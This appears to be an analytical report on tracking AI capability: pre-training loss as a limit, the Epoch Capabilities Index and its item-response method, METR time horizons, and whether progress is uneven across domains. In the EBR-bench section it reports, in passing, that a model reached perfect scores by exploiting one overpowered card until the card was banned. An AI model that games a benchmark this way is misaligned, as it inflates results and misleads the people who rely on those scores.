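|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

Three models with almost the same loss are 22 points apart in capability, and GPT-4.5 scores below o3 despite its lower loss. So although loss has a more consistent unit than a benchmark score, it fails to rank finished models correctly, which is an easier task. Kaplan concludes that a low loss guarantees some minimum capability but doesn't limit how capable a model can be.

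His other objections concern Pachocki's proposal that developers agree not to go below certain levels of loss until they understand and can monitor their models better. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), he argues that such limits would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, and that companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods. The levels of loss at different companies also aren't comparable, because each company tests on its own data.

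An estimate for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, supports Kaplan's main point. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared reasoning models whose underlying models had the same loss. Their ECI scores still rose about half as fast as those of the best open-weight models, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. A chart of loss would have shown none of that improvement. Ivanov isn't sure the result holds for the leading companies' private models.

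Companies could also manipulate the measure if a limit depended on it. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that never uses the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, yet its loss would be infinite on any text containing a Z, because it gives Z a probability of zero and the logarithm of zero is infinitely negative. Auditors would notice this trick, but subtler ones might be hard to tell from ordinary design choices.

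Loss doesn't give the distance to the ceiling either. Part of any text is unpredictable even to a perfect model, so the lowest achievable loss is above zero, and Pachocki acknowledges that nobody knows what it is. An analyst can only measure the distance to a chosen milestone. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Reaching that range from 0.76 would take five or six months at the pace since February 2026, or about three years at the earlier pace.

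## How can short-lived benchmarks be joined into one long scale?

GPQA Diamond stayed useful for two and a half years, which is long for a recent benchmark but short for measuring a trend. A longer record has to combine several tests, but 60% on one test may take far more ability than 60% on another.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, proposes a way to join short-lived benchmarks into one long scale. It uses benchmark scores to estimate one number for each AI model, its capability, and two for each benchmark, its difficulty and its slope. Epoch AI publishes regularly updated results as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

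The method is adapted from item response theory, which statisticians developed to compare students who had taken different exams. Item response theory works from the answers to single questions, and estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together. Ho and colleagues treat a whole benchmark roughly as if it were one question, with the score in place of the chance of a right answer:

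predicted score = σ(α(C − D)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

The log-odds of a model's predicted score on a benchmark equal α(C − D), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should therefore score 50%.

The slope determines how quickly scores climb. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, WeirdML with a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI with a slope of 0.21. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs to gain about 35 index points on WeirdML but about 13 on ARC-AGI. The best models have recently gained about 14 points a year, so this would take them two and a half years on WeirdML and 11 months on ARC-AGI. The essay *A benchmark is a sensor* attributes slopes to how much the questions vary in difficulty. If all the questions are about equally hard, a test separates models well,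 but only within a narrow band of ability. A test with very varied questions covers a wider band, but its results are noisier because it has few questions at each level.

### Comparing models that never took the same test

In this invented example, an old model took only an easy test and a new model took only a hard one. A third model, released between them, took both.

| Model | Easy test | Hard test |
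|---|---|---|
| Old | 27% | not tested |
| Middle | 73% | 12% |
| New | not tested | 50% |

For simplicity, both tests have a slope of 1 and the easy test has a difficulty of 0. The old model's score of 27% on the easy test has log-odds of −1, so its capability is −1. The middle model's score of 73% has log-odds of 1, so its capability is 1. The middle model's score of 12% on the hard test has log-odds of −2, so the hard test's difficulty is 2 units above that model's capability, at 3. The new model scored 50% on the hard test, so its capability equals that test's difficulty, 3.

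The new model is therefore 4 units ahead of the old one, although they have no test in common. The formula also predicts the missing scores, which are 95% for the new model on the easy test and 2% for the old model on the hard one.

This comparison depends heavily on the middle model. If that model were unusually good at the hard test and scored 27% on it, the estimates of the hard test's difficulty and the new model's capability would both be 2. The comparison depends just as much on the slopes. If the hard test had a slope of 2, the original four scores would also put the new model at 2. Four scores aren't enough to estimate the slopes, so a real analysis needs many models that took overlapping sets of tests.

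### Fitting the scale

Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Some scores came from Epoch's own runs and the rest from outside sources, which often tested different models in different ways. They left out any model with three or fewer scores, because such models do little to connect the benchmarks.

A program then adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together to make this quantity as small as possible, as Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* sets out for the earlier version of the public index:

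sum of (predicted score − actual score)² + [0.1 / (M + 2B − 2)] × (sum of the squares of every α, D and C)

M is the number of models and B is the number of benchmarks. The first part measures how badly the formula fits, and the second penalizes extreme values. With 179 models and 38 benchmarks, the factor in square brackets is about 0.0004, so the penalty has little influence unless a model or benchmark has few scores.

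The program doesn't use release dates or the amount of computing that went into each model, so if capability turns out to rise steadily over time, the team didn't build that trend into the method.

The scores don't determine the scale's zero or unit. Adding 5 to every capability and difficulty leaves the differences between them unchanged, so the predicted scores stay the same. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving the slopes also leaves the predicted scores the same. To set both the zero and the unit, Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, a common-sense test from 2019, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On their scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 has 2.09 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The public index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. One unit in the paper is worth about 24 index points.

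### Growth rate and time horizons

Among models that set a record on release, capability rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. That is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, or 13 index points. The rate doesn't depend much on any particular benchmark. Repeating the fit 100 times, each time leaving out a random selection of benchmarks, gave a median of 0.54, with 95% of the results between 0.43 and 0.64.

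The starting date makes more difference. The main analysis begins in 2023, and adding about 100 older scores lowers the rate from 0.55 to 0.42, with an interval from 0.37 to 0.46. Those early results are sparse, so 0.55 is the better figure for recent years, but it shouldn't be extended back to GPT-3.

A capability of 2.65 means little by itself. Ho and colleagues therefore related capability to METR's time horizons. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models with both measurements and checked it on the others:

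time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

The line explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon (an R² of 0.85). Most single benchmarks explained less, with a median R² of 0.62 across the 18 that had enough data.

A year's gain of 0.55 units multiplies the time horizon by e^(3.69 × 0.55), or about 7.6, because the −4.58 in the formula cancels out. The time horizon therefore doubles every ln 2 / (3.69 × 0.55) = 0.34 years, or about four months. The paper's main text gives around five months, but this calculation appears in a footnote with the result of four. Uncertainty in the growth rate alone gives a range of 3.4 to 5 months. METR's own revised estimate for models from 2024 and 2025 is also about four months.

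The R² of 0.85 is weaker evidence than it looks, because both capability and time horizons have risen over time, and any two quantities that do so will correlate even if they are otherwise unrelated. A stricter test would compare models released at about the same time. Epoch AI has also since added METR's time horizons to the benchmarks in its index, so the two measures now agree partly because one is used to calculate the other.

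### A forecast for 2028

Ho and colleagues extend the line by three years and forecast a capability of about 4.4 in October 2028. They translate this into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks.

The 17 weeks in the forecast seem to be weeks of 168 hours, counting nights and weekends. At a capability of 4.4, the formula gives about 1,900 hours, or 11 such weeks. It gives 17 weeks at a capability of 4.5, a figure that also appears in the paper. The forecast is much bolder than it sounds, because 17 of these weeks equal about 71 weeks of work for a person who works 40 hours a week.

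Ho and colleagues also tested the method on past data. A line fitted to the data available at the start of September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the next year's progress. They chose that date as a hard case, because OpenAI released the first reasoning models later that month and every subsequent record in the data came from a reasoning model. Including scores from before 2023 would have made the forecast even lower. This is only one test over one year, but it suggests that a straight line works tolerably well until developers find a new way to improve their models.

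### The public index in late 2026

Epoch AI published a table of record-setting models in September 2026. Some of them appear here with two later models:

| Model | Release | ECI score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
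| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0 to 157.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | autumn 2026 | 166 | not given |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 | not given |

The score for GPT-6 Astra comes from Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, and the latest record comes from *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

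From September 2024 to June 2026, the records rose by 14 points a year, close to the 13 implied by the paper. Epoch's trend line reaches 168 in the week Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, with a 90% prediction interval of about 164 to 174. The model scored 174, at the top of that range. The 2025 forecast was also too low. Converted to index points, it gives about 167 for November 2026, roughly half a year of progress below the actual record.

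Some of the smaller records may not be real. Claude Fable 5 scored less than a point above GPT-5.5 Pro, and their intervals overlap almost completely. Scores also shift when Epoch refits the index, even for models with no new results. GPT-5.6 Sol had 161 points in the September data and 162 in Lee's analysis.

The spacing between models has been stable, however. The paper lists capability estimates for 15 notable models besides the two that fix the public scale. When converted to index points, all 15 estimates are within 2.5 points of the models' September 2026 scores, after a year in which Epoch added many new models. This is good evidence that the index doesn't depend on one particular choice of data, although both versions use the same S-shaped curve.

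Epoch has since switched to a Bayesian method for fitting the curve, which produces a range of plausible values for each capability, difficulty and slope. It also estimates how noisy each benchmark is and gives noisier ones less weight. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says that the new method gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models.

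The new method can't process a score of exactly 100%, so Epoch replaces it with 99.9%. Tim H (2026) points out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the results depend on this choice. The calculation uses the logarithm of the failure rate, which is −6.9 for a score of 99.9% but −4.6 for 99%, although on most tests the difference is only a question or two. Perfect scores are most common among the strongest models, so the choice probably matters most for the newest records.

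### Testing the assumptions

#### One number per model

Ho and colleagues used a single number to describe each model because hardly anyone had tried to join benchmarks this way, and they wanted to see whether the simplest version would be informative. None of them believes that one number fully describes a model. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explains an average of 81% of the variation, although some developers' models do better or worse than predicted in particular fields. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.90 between single benchmarks and the index, with a range from 0.46 to 0.96. Those figures make the index look better than it is, because it's calculated from the same benchmarks and newer models tend to do better on nearly all of them.

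The assumption fits people much less well. Non-experts solve many visual puzzles that the best models of early 2025 could not, but do little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions, where those models did well. No single number can reproduce both results, so there is no clear position for a human baseline on the index. Ho and colleagues suggest that later versions could estimate several abilities for each model.

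#### Scores from 0% to 100%

The formula assumes that a very weak model scores 0% and a very strong one scores 100%. With a slope of 1, a model that gets 25% by guessing on a multiple-choice test comes out only 1.1 units below the test's difficulty, however weak it is. Faulty questions make strong models look weaker than they are. If 43% of the answers in the key are wrong, so that a perfect model scores 57%, its estimated ability is just 0.3 units above the difficulty.

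The paper acknowledges both problems, and the public index now corrects for them by rescaling scores between the floor and the highest attainable score. Epoch uses an error rate of 43% for the first version of FrontierMath's easier tiers, so a raw score of 50% becomes 88%. This works only if someone has measured the error rate, and few benchmarks have had such a thorough audit.

#### The difficulty of new tests

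Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. Models have so far scored close to zero on these tests, and the bottom of an S-curve is too flat to show where its middle lies.

For example, if a model with a capability of 2 scores 2% on a new test and GPT-5, with 2.65, scores 4%, the formula gives a difficulty of 5.5. If GPT-5 scored 6% instead, the difficulty would be only 4.2. That two-percentage-point difference changes the estimate by 1.3 units, or more than two years of progress at the paper's rate. The estimate improves once models reach the middle of the test's range. To keep such tests from distorting the capability estimates, Epoch now includes a model only if at least four of its rescaled scores are between 10% and 90%.

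#### Tests that count twice

Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight, even though the questions and answers would be the same. Item response theory avoids this by using results for individual questions. Ho and colleagues used whole-benchmark scores because they wanted to cover a wide variety of tasks and many benchmarks don't publish question-level results. They recommend collecting question-level results and adapting the method to them.

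This problem occurs in the current index, which includes ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, two versions of OSWorld, and separate entries for FrontierMath's easier and harder tiers. The newer or harder version adds information about strong models, but a model that is unusually good at visual puzzles still gets credit for that skill twice. Epoch does prevent one form of double counting by using only the corrected score in the fit when a model has taken both the old and the corrected version of a FrontierMath benchmark.

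#### The choice of benchmarks

The paper's benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning, as it acknowledges, and cover only a small part of economically useful work. Leaving out benchmarks at random doesn't test for this, because the remaining ones lean the same way. If models improve faster at mathematics than at office work, the index will overstate progress in office work even if it measures the average precisely.

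The authors reply that others can apply the method to a different set of benchmarks or give more weight to those they trust. This is fair in principle, but it requires enough models with scores on the same tests, and realistic tests tend to be new and expensive to run. The public index has broadened, with additions such as the Remote Labor Index, which uses real freelance projects.

### Equal steps and a movable ceiling

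The joined scale partly corrects for the mix of easy and hard tasks in a benchmark. If most tasks are about equally difficult, the benchmark's fitted curve is steep, so a jump in its scores doesn't count as a leap in ability. But the correction fails for a benchmark that has easy and hard tasks with nothing in between, because its scores don't follow an S-curve.

The size of a step on the joined scale still depends on the assumed curve, as it does with log-odds. Ho and colleagues also tried replacing the S-curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%. With the straight line, a rise from 50% to 73% counts for more than three times as much as a rise from 88% to 95%, while with the S-curve the two count about equally. Both predicted held-out scores almost equally well, with an R² of 0.864 for the S-curve and 0.868 for the straight line, so we can't tell from the scores which spacing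 is right.

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* treats this as a minor problem for the overall trend, since replacing the index scores with ranks gives a similar picture (correlation about 0.97). Its more serious objection is that benchmark makers design their tests around current models. If progress slowed while each new test covered a narrower range of ability, raw scores could keep rising as fast as before. The fitted slopes are meant to correct for this, but can do so only if every benchmark follows the same curve, shifted or stretched. The essay presents this as doubtful for tests as different as chess puzzles and science questions.

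Epoch AI also warns that a steady rise in the index doesn't necessarily mean a steady rise in other measures. For example, when it launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon.

The joined scale has no fixed ceiling, because researchers can extend it upwards by making harder tests. There is therefore no overall distance to the ceiling, but an analyst can calculate how far a model is from a chosen score on a chosen test. A model at 150 index points, GPT-5's level, is expected to score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI, which is 31 and 18 percentage points short of 90%. On the joined scale, those gaps are 23 and 6 index points. At 14 index points a year, closing them would take about 20 months for WeirdML and five for ARC-AGI. WeirdML would take about four times as long, although its gap in percentage points is less than twice as large.

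## Is progress uneven across kinds of task?

Epoch AI's general index gives each model a single number, so it can't show whether progress is faster on some kinds of task than on others. Epoch also publishes separate versions for mathematics and software engineering, but it rescales both to match the general index, so they can't show which field is advancing faster. Comparing kinds of task requires other measures, and the right one depends on what "uneven" means.

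It can mean that models are better at some kinds of task than at others, that they are improving faster at some, or that the gap between their strong and weak areas is growing. These claims are easy to confuse. Suppose the log-odds of the best score rise by 2 a year on two invented benchmarks, D and E, but E is three years behind:

| Year | Best score on D | Best score on E | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
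| 0 | 5% | 0.01% | 5 |
| 1 | 28% | 0.1% | 28 |
| 2 | 74% | 0.7% | 73 |
| 3 | 96% | 5% | 91 |
| 4 | 99% | 28% | 71 |
| 5 | 99.9% | 74% | 26 |

Models improve equally fast on D and E when progress is measured in log-odds, but someone looking only at the scores after two years would conclude that they were improving rapidly on D and hardly at all on E. The gap in points widens for three years and then shrinks, while E stays three years behind D throughout.

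An analyst can compare levels by setting each score against the human score on the same benchmark. Comparing speeds requires either a unit that means roughly the same thing in both areas, such as doublings of the time horizon per year, or two series that start from similar scores. Showing that a gap is widening requires measurements from at least two dates, and the time lag is a safer way to express the gap than the difference in points.

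### Language and vision up to 2021

The broadest comparison of fields is now history. The 3,765 benchmarks that Ott and colleagues studied span 947 tasks in language processing and computer vision. Since most of the floors and ceilings were unknown, the team measured each new record against the benchmark's own range of results:

relative improvement = (new record − previous record) / (last record − first record)

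On the VQA leaderboard, the record rose 2.7 points, from HieCoAtt's 61.8% to SAAA's 64.5%. If the series covered only this period, MCB's 2.4-point gain would be a relative improvement of 89%, although it closed only 6% of the gap to 100%.

The relative improvements on a benchmark always add up to 100%, whether the last record is nearly perfect or has stalled at 30%. The range from the first record to the last grows with each new record, so its final size is unknown until the series ends. On ARC-AGI-2, the rise from 3.0% to 37.6% in 2025 made up the whole range at the time. After GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, the same rise made up only 37% of it. The measure can therefore show when a benchmark's gains came and whether they came in bursts, but not how far the best models are from a true ceiling or whether one field gained more than another.

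The team also used a program to group frontier series with similar curves. They included only series with at least five records over at least a year, which left 1,079 series from 654 benchmarks. Of these, 460 (43%) rose fairly steadily, 378 (35%) came close to their highest score early and then gained little, and 241 (22%) stayed nearly flat before a sharp rise. Some of the sharp rises may be steady climbs that look like jumps because Papers With Code missed some records.

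Language and vision differed mainly in timing. In vision, steady progress on image classification began in 2013, followed by advances in 3D vision from 2016, image generation from 2017 and learning from a few examples in 2018 and 2019. Language tasks such as question answering and sentiment analysis became active between 2014 and 2016, but relative improvements stayed modest until 2018. Larger gains clustered slightly in 2018 and 2019, which Ott and colleagues tentatively attribute to models getting better at language while benchmark scores still had room to rise. They found no similarly simple pattern in vision.

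Rapid progress began earlier in vision than in language, but these data don't show that either field moved faster. Researchers also took convolutional networks from vision to language and later adapted transformers, the design behind today's language models, to vision. A field that lags can therefore catch up by borrowing methods from another.

### Time horizons in different domains

A more recent comparison, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), measures speed in a common unit. It estimates how long people need for the tasks in nine existing benchmarks, then uses published scores to calculate models' time horizons on each.

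| Kind of task | Time horizon in the first half of 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, contest mathematics, programming | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer or website | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | Not on the same scale | About 20 months |
| Questions about videos | No meaningful value | None |

Programming and computer use had very different time horizons, but the horizons grew at similar speeds. If two horizons both double every four months and one is 50 times as long as the other, the weaker area is behind by 5.6 doublings, or just under two years. The gap in minutes would grow eightfold every year, but the lag would stay the same. METR also puts the lag between programming and computer use at about two years.

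Self-driving is the clearest case of progress at a different speed. METR's measure for Tesla's system grew by about 50% a year, while the horizon on practice problems for the AIME mathematics contest doubled every three months, which is 16-fold a year. The comparison is loose because METR used a separate method for Tesla's data, based on how long the system drives between failures. A technology that improves slowly can also already be capable. According to Stanford HAI, Waymo's driverless cars were making about 450,000 trips a week in 2025.

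The individual estimates are rough. For many benchmarks METR had only a total score, which isn't enough to determine both the horizon and how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. It therefore used the average steepness from its own software tasks, where each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. When METR checked this assumption against more detailed data from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, it found that the assumption made progress look too fast. The human times are also uncertain. For MATH, a METR researcher timed himself on the questions.

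The time horizon doesn't make sense on some benchmarks. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that decline would give a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, but a question about a long video may depend on only a few moments in it. METR left video out of its main comparison.

METR had data on too few short-horizon domains to say whether such domains would catch up or stall. On OSWorld, its main example, the best score had reached 72.6% by the end of 2025, just above the 72.4% success rate of the people in the original OSWorld study. But OSWorld's tasks are short, so that score can't show whether models also handle computer work that takes people several hours. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR still expects horizons for economically valuable tasks to differ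 by several orders of magnitude.

### Where people still lead

A chart in the 2026 AI Index compares models with human baselines on several kinds of task. Models meet or exceed the baseline for labelling images, general language tests, graduate-level science and contest mathematics, and are close to it for software repairs and computer use. This suggests that abilities are converging, but the baselines come from different groups of people. GPQA Diamond uses experts in the field and OSWorld uses ordinary computer users, so reaching 100% of the human baseline means something different on each test. The chart also covers only tasks that suit structured tests.

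Performance levels reported elsewhere in the same edition vary widely between tasks. Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 of 42 points at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, while the best model on ClockBench read analogue clocks correctly 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people. Robots succeeded at 89.4% of the tasks in RLBench, a simulation, but at only 12% of real household tasks. The robot results come from a single field, so a label such as "robotics" can hide differences as large as those between fields.

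In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) argue that models are overtaking experts on bounded, well-specified tasks, typically going from well below expert level to above it within one or two years. They see a lasting human advantage in four areas: working reliably over long periods, handling unfamiliar problems, knowing when one is wrong, and learning from little data and acting in the physical world, which they treat as a single area.

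Further progress widens the gap between AI and people on tasks where models have passed the experts, but narrows it on long tasks, where models are behind. Margondai and colleagues therefore reject the common statement that the gap is widening.

Their list of human advantages already needs revision. As evidence that people are better at unfamiliar problems, they cite scores below 5% on ARC-AGI-2, but GPT-6.2 Astra now scores 95.8%. Its successor, ARC-AGI-3, counts the actions a solver takes in an unfamiliar interactive environment. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model needed fewer actions than the human baseline on levels it completed. For long tasks, they cite RE-Bench, on which people scored twice as high as AI when both had 32 hours. By the end of 2025, the best result on that benchmark was slightly above the expert level.

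Very long software tasks also now look within reach. In MirrorCode, models work for up to several weeks to rebuild existing programs from scratch, some of them tens of thousands of lines long. Bogaart and colleagues report that the best model scored 56% as of July 2026. Margondai and colleagues' evidence on household robots is harder to dismiss, although progress on robot-control benchmarks has sped up since June 2026.

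#### Learning from experience

Epoch AI's EBR-bench shows how quickly a weakness can shrink. Models repeatedly play Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card-based board game, and may take notes between attempts. *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), published on 1 July, reported that models did not improve over as many as 30 playthroughs. An experienced human player had achieved 20 of the 21 objectives, far more than any model.

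The models also played poorly from turn to turn. In this game a player loses cards through "fatigue", and the day ends when the deck runs out. An expert loses about 0.6 cards a round and a player making random moves loses 3.5, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both lost 2.1. Even a detailed strategy guide helped the models complete only 2 to 3.5 more objectives, although Epoch later wrote a better guide that helped more.

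This had changed by the autumn. Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, a page that lists one researcher's reports, says that GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score in more than half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. Epoch has since banned the card. Its benchmark page, *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, now reports that average performance is above the median human participant's and occasionally a result matches the best participant's.

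Epoch AI tests whether models learn from practice by comparing a model's result after ten playthroughs with its result when it gets only two, since a model with a high score could have played well from the start. At the end of July, the differences were negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained 5 objectives from the extra practice in one setting, and other leading models gained 2 to 3. The benchmark may still understate what models can learn, because outside auditors judged in July that the set-up for taking notes held them back.

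AI is probably still weak at learning from experience, but other tests also show it improving. Within months, leading models went from being barely able to beat the card game Slay the Spire to winning more than 90% of games at the easiest setting, though at most 20% at the hardest. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench*, which tracks how agents improve during long tasks, finds that their learning speed doubles about every three months.

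### Series that start from similar scores

Two benchmarks in AI Digest's forecasting survey for 2025 make a useful pair, because they started the year at nearly the same score. Cybench started somewhat higher:

| Benchmark | Start of 2025 | End of 2025 | Gain in points | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 72.6% | 48 | 2.1 |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 24% | 40.7% | 17 | 0.8 |
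| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 82% | 47 | 2.1 |

Models gained almost three times as many points on OSWorld as on FrontierMath. Faulty problems in FrontierMath account for part of the difference. With a ceiling of 57%, which Epoch AI uses for the easier tiers of the original version, FrontierMath's change in log-odds rises from 0.8 to 1.2, still well below OSWorld's 2.1. This is decent evidence that speeds differed in 2025, and the faster area had the much shorter time horizon.

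Equal starting scores don't make the comparison entirely fair. If OSWorld's tasks are closer in difficulty than FrontierMath's, the same gain in ability would raise its score more. FrontierMath ranges from problems that a good student might manage to ones that take a specialist days, so we would expect its score to rise more slowly.

Scores on Humanity's Last Exam and ARC-AGI-2 also started close together but rose faster on ARC-AGI-2, even after accounting for the exam's faulty answers. This comparison is no evidence that models improve faster at expert knowledge than at unfamiliar puzzles.

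Raw speeds are hard to interpret unless the benchmarks start from similar scores. Krakauer fitted straight lines to the scores of successive models and found gains of 9 points a year on MMLU and 34 on MATH. The two benchmarks differ in starting score, ceiling and mix of easy and hard questions, and any of these could explain much of the gap.

### One general ability or several?

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Some researchers take this as evidence of a general ability, like the general factor that psychologists find in human test scores. But progress can be uneven even when scores are correlated. If three successive models score 20%, 50% and 80% on a coding test, and 2%, 3.5% and 5% on household tasks, the two sets of scores are perfectly correlated, although the models gained twenty times as many points on coding.

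Correlations between benchmark scores show whether the same models lead in different areas, but not how good models are in each area or how fast they are improving, because the calculation removes each benchmark's average and spread.

#### The case for a general factor

Krakauer collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, from 2019 to 2025, covering 42% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. He applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted mix of scores that accounts for the most variation between models. Across 19 models with scores on the same five benchmarks, one such mix accounted for 90% of the variation. In human test batteries, the general factor typically accounts for 40% to 60%.

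Krakauer then removed a straight-line time trend from each benchmark's scores to account for the general improvement of newer models, and the share fell to 77%. So even among models of the same age, those that were unusually good at one of these tests tended to be good at the others.

Greg Burnham's analysis for Epoch AI, *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, used the wider range of benchmarks behind the Epoch Capabilities Index and found that the main component accounted for only about half the variation. This figure is more representative of AI abilities in general, because Krakauer's five benchmarks were all text tests of knowledge, mathematics and short programs. It might be somewhat too high, since Burnham filled gaps in the data with scores from similar models.

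#### The case for specialisation

Krakauer argues that the general factor has weakened as developers have taken different approaches. On the five benchmarks, its share fell from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 77% for those released between April and September 2024. On four benchmarks, its share was 64% for later models.

The evidence for this fall from 92% to 77% is thin. In the five-benchmark comparison, the first two groups contain seven models each and the last contains four. Krakauer says time can't explain the fall because models improve little within six months, but the earlier period lasted thirteen months, so those models had more time to improve together. In the full dataset, removing the time trend lowered the share by 13 points, nearly as much as the 15-point fall he attributes to specialisation. Saturation could also lower the share, because the small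 score differences that remain are largely noise, which doesn't correlate across benchmarks.

Krakauer also finds signs that gains in one skill come at the expense of another. After he subtracted the general factor, seven of the ten pairs of benchmarks were negatively correlated. But much of this results from arithmetic. The general factor weights the five benchmarks almost equally, so what remains of a model's scores must add up to nearly zero, and a model that is above expectation on one test has to be below it on others. With five equally variable tests, this alone makes the average correlation −0.25, and Krakauer's figure is −0.24.

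The pairing of competition mathematics with graduate-level science, and of school arithmetic with short programs, might still mean something. But in an appendix, Krakauer finds no second factor that stands out from chance, and the last group is too small to test.

Epoch AI found a second component of borderline significance. Models score high on it if they do well at office tasks and computer use but badly on video questions, visual physics puzzles and the hardest mathematics. The top five models on it were all versions of Claude. Since Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, Burnham takes this as modest evidence that developers get the abilities they train for.

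The models' deviations from their predicted scores are consistent with this. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models beat their predicted scores on SWE-bench Verified but fell short on GeoBench, a test with images, while Google's Gemini models did the reverse. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that Claude's lead in software engineering persists across most generations. Its deficit in mathematics may be closing, since the mathematics scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within a point of their general scores.

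A general index can hide differences in progress between kinds of task. Epoch AI's *FAQ* notes that a specialised model may receive a low score despite being very capable in its own field. Gains can also be uneven within a single release. Artificial Analysis, as quoted by Willison (2026), gave GPT-6 Astra the same overall score as its predecessor but 2 points more on its index for coding agents.

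#### Would both theories predict the same scores?

Burnham describes two possible worlds that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on all tasks, so a developer who improves it gets better results on all of them. In the "contingent" world, abilities are separate, and models improve at everything only because developers work on everything.

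The difference matters for tasks that nobody has trained models to do. In the deep world, models would improve at them without the extra data and spending that each task would need in the contingent world. Burnham suggests testing models on something unusual and checking whether the results follow general capability.

EBR-bench comes close to such a test. In July, Epoch took models' poor results as evidence that they were still limited by their training data. The rapid gains since then support the deep world, unless developers had begun to train models on similar games. Outsiders can't check this, because companies don't publish their training data. The evidence so far fits a mixture of the two worlds, with a large component shared across tasks and clear effects of each developer's priorities.

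### Do easily checked tasks improve faster?

One popular explanation for uneven progress is that models improve fastest on tasks where a computer can check their work. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a checker scores the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. A program can compare answers with the correct ones, or run tests on new code, thousands of times an hour. Judging a legal brief takes an expert's time, and practising household chores takes a robot, a room and a person to reset the room after each failure.

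The pattern of fast and slow areas roughly fits this explanation. Mathematics and programming had some of the shortest doubling times in METR's comparison, while self-driving had by far the longest. METR also reports that agents do much worse when evaluators judge their work as a whole than when automatic tests score it. Code may pass every test and still be unfit to use. This result concerns the level of performance, so it would support the explanation for speed only if the gap between the two kinds of scoring had grown over time.

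Some evidence suggests that progress can also be fast on tasks that can't be checked automatically. GDPval is OpenAI's set of 1,320 work tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals compare the models' work with a human expert's without knowing who produced each. Margondai and colleagues report that performance roughly tripled from the 2024 generation of models to the 2025 generation, whose best model matched or beat the human expert in just under half the comparisons. OpenAI ran the test itself, and the graders often disagreed. Still, a tripling in about a year is hard to reconcile with slow progress wherever automatic checking is impossible.

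Models also struggle with some tasks that are easy to check. A program can easily check a clock reading, yet the best model on ClockBench failed half the time. EBR-bench has a clear numerical score, but until recently models didn't improve at it with practice. OSWorld and FrontierMath are both scored automatically, but their scores rose at very different speeds in 2025. Claude has long lagged in mathematics, where answers are easy to check, which suggests that developers' priorities matter as well.

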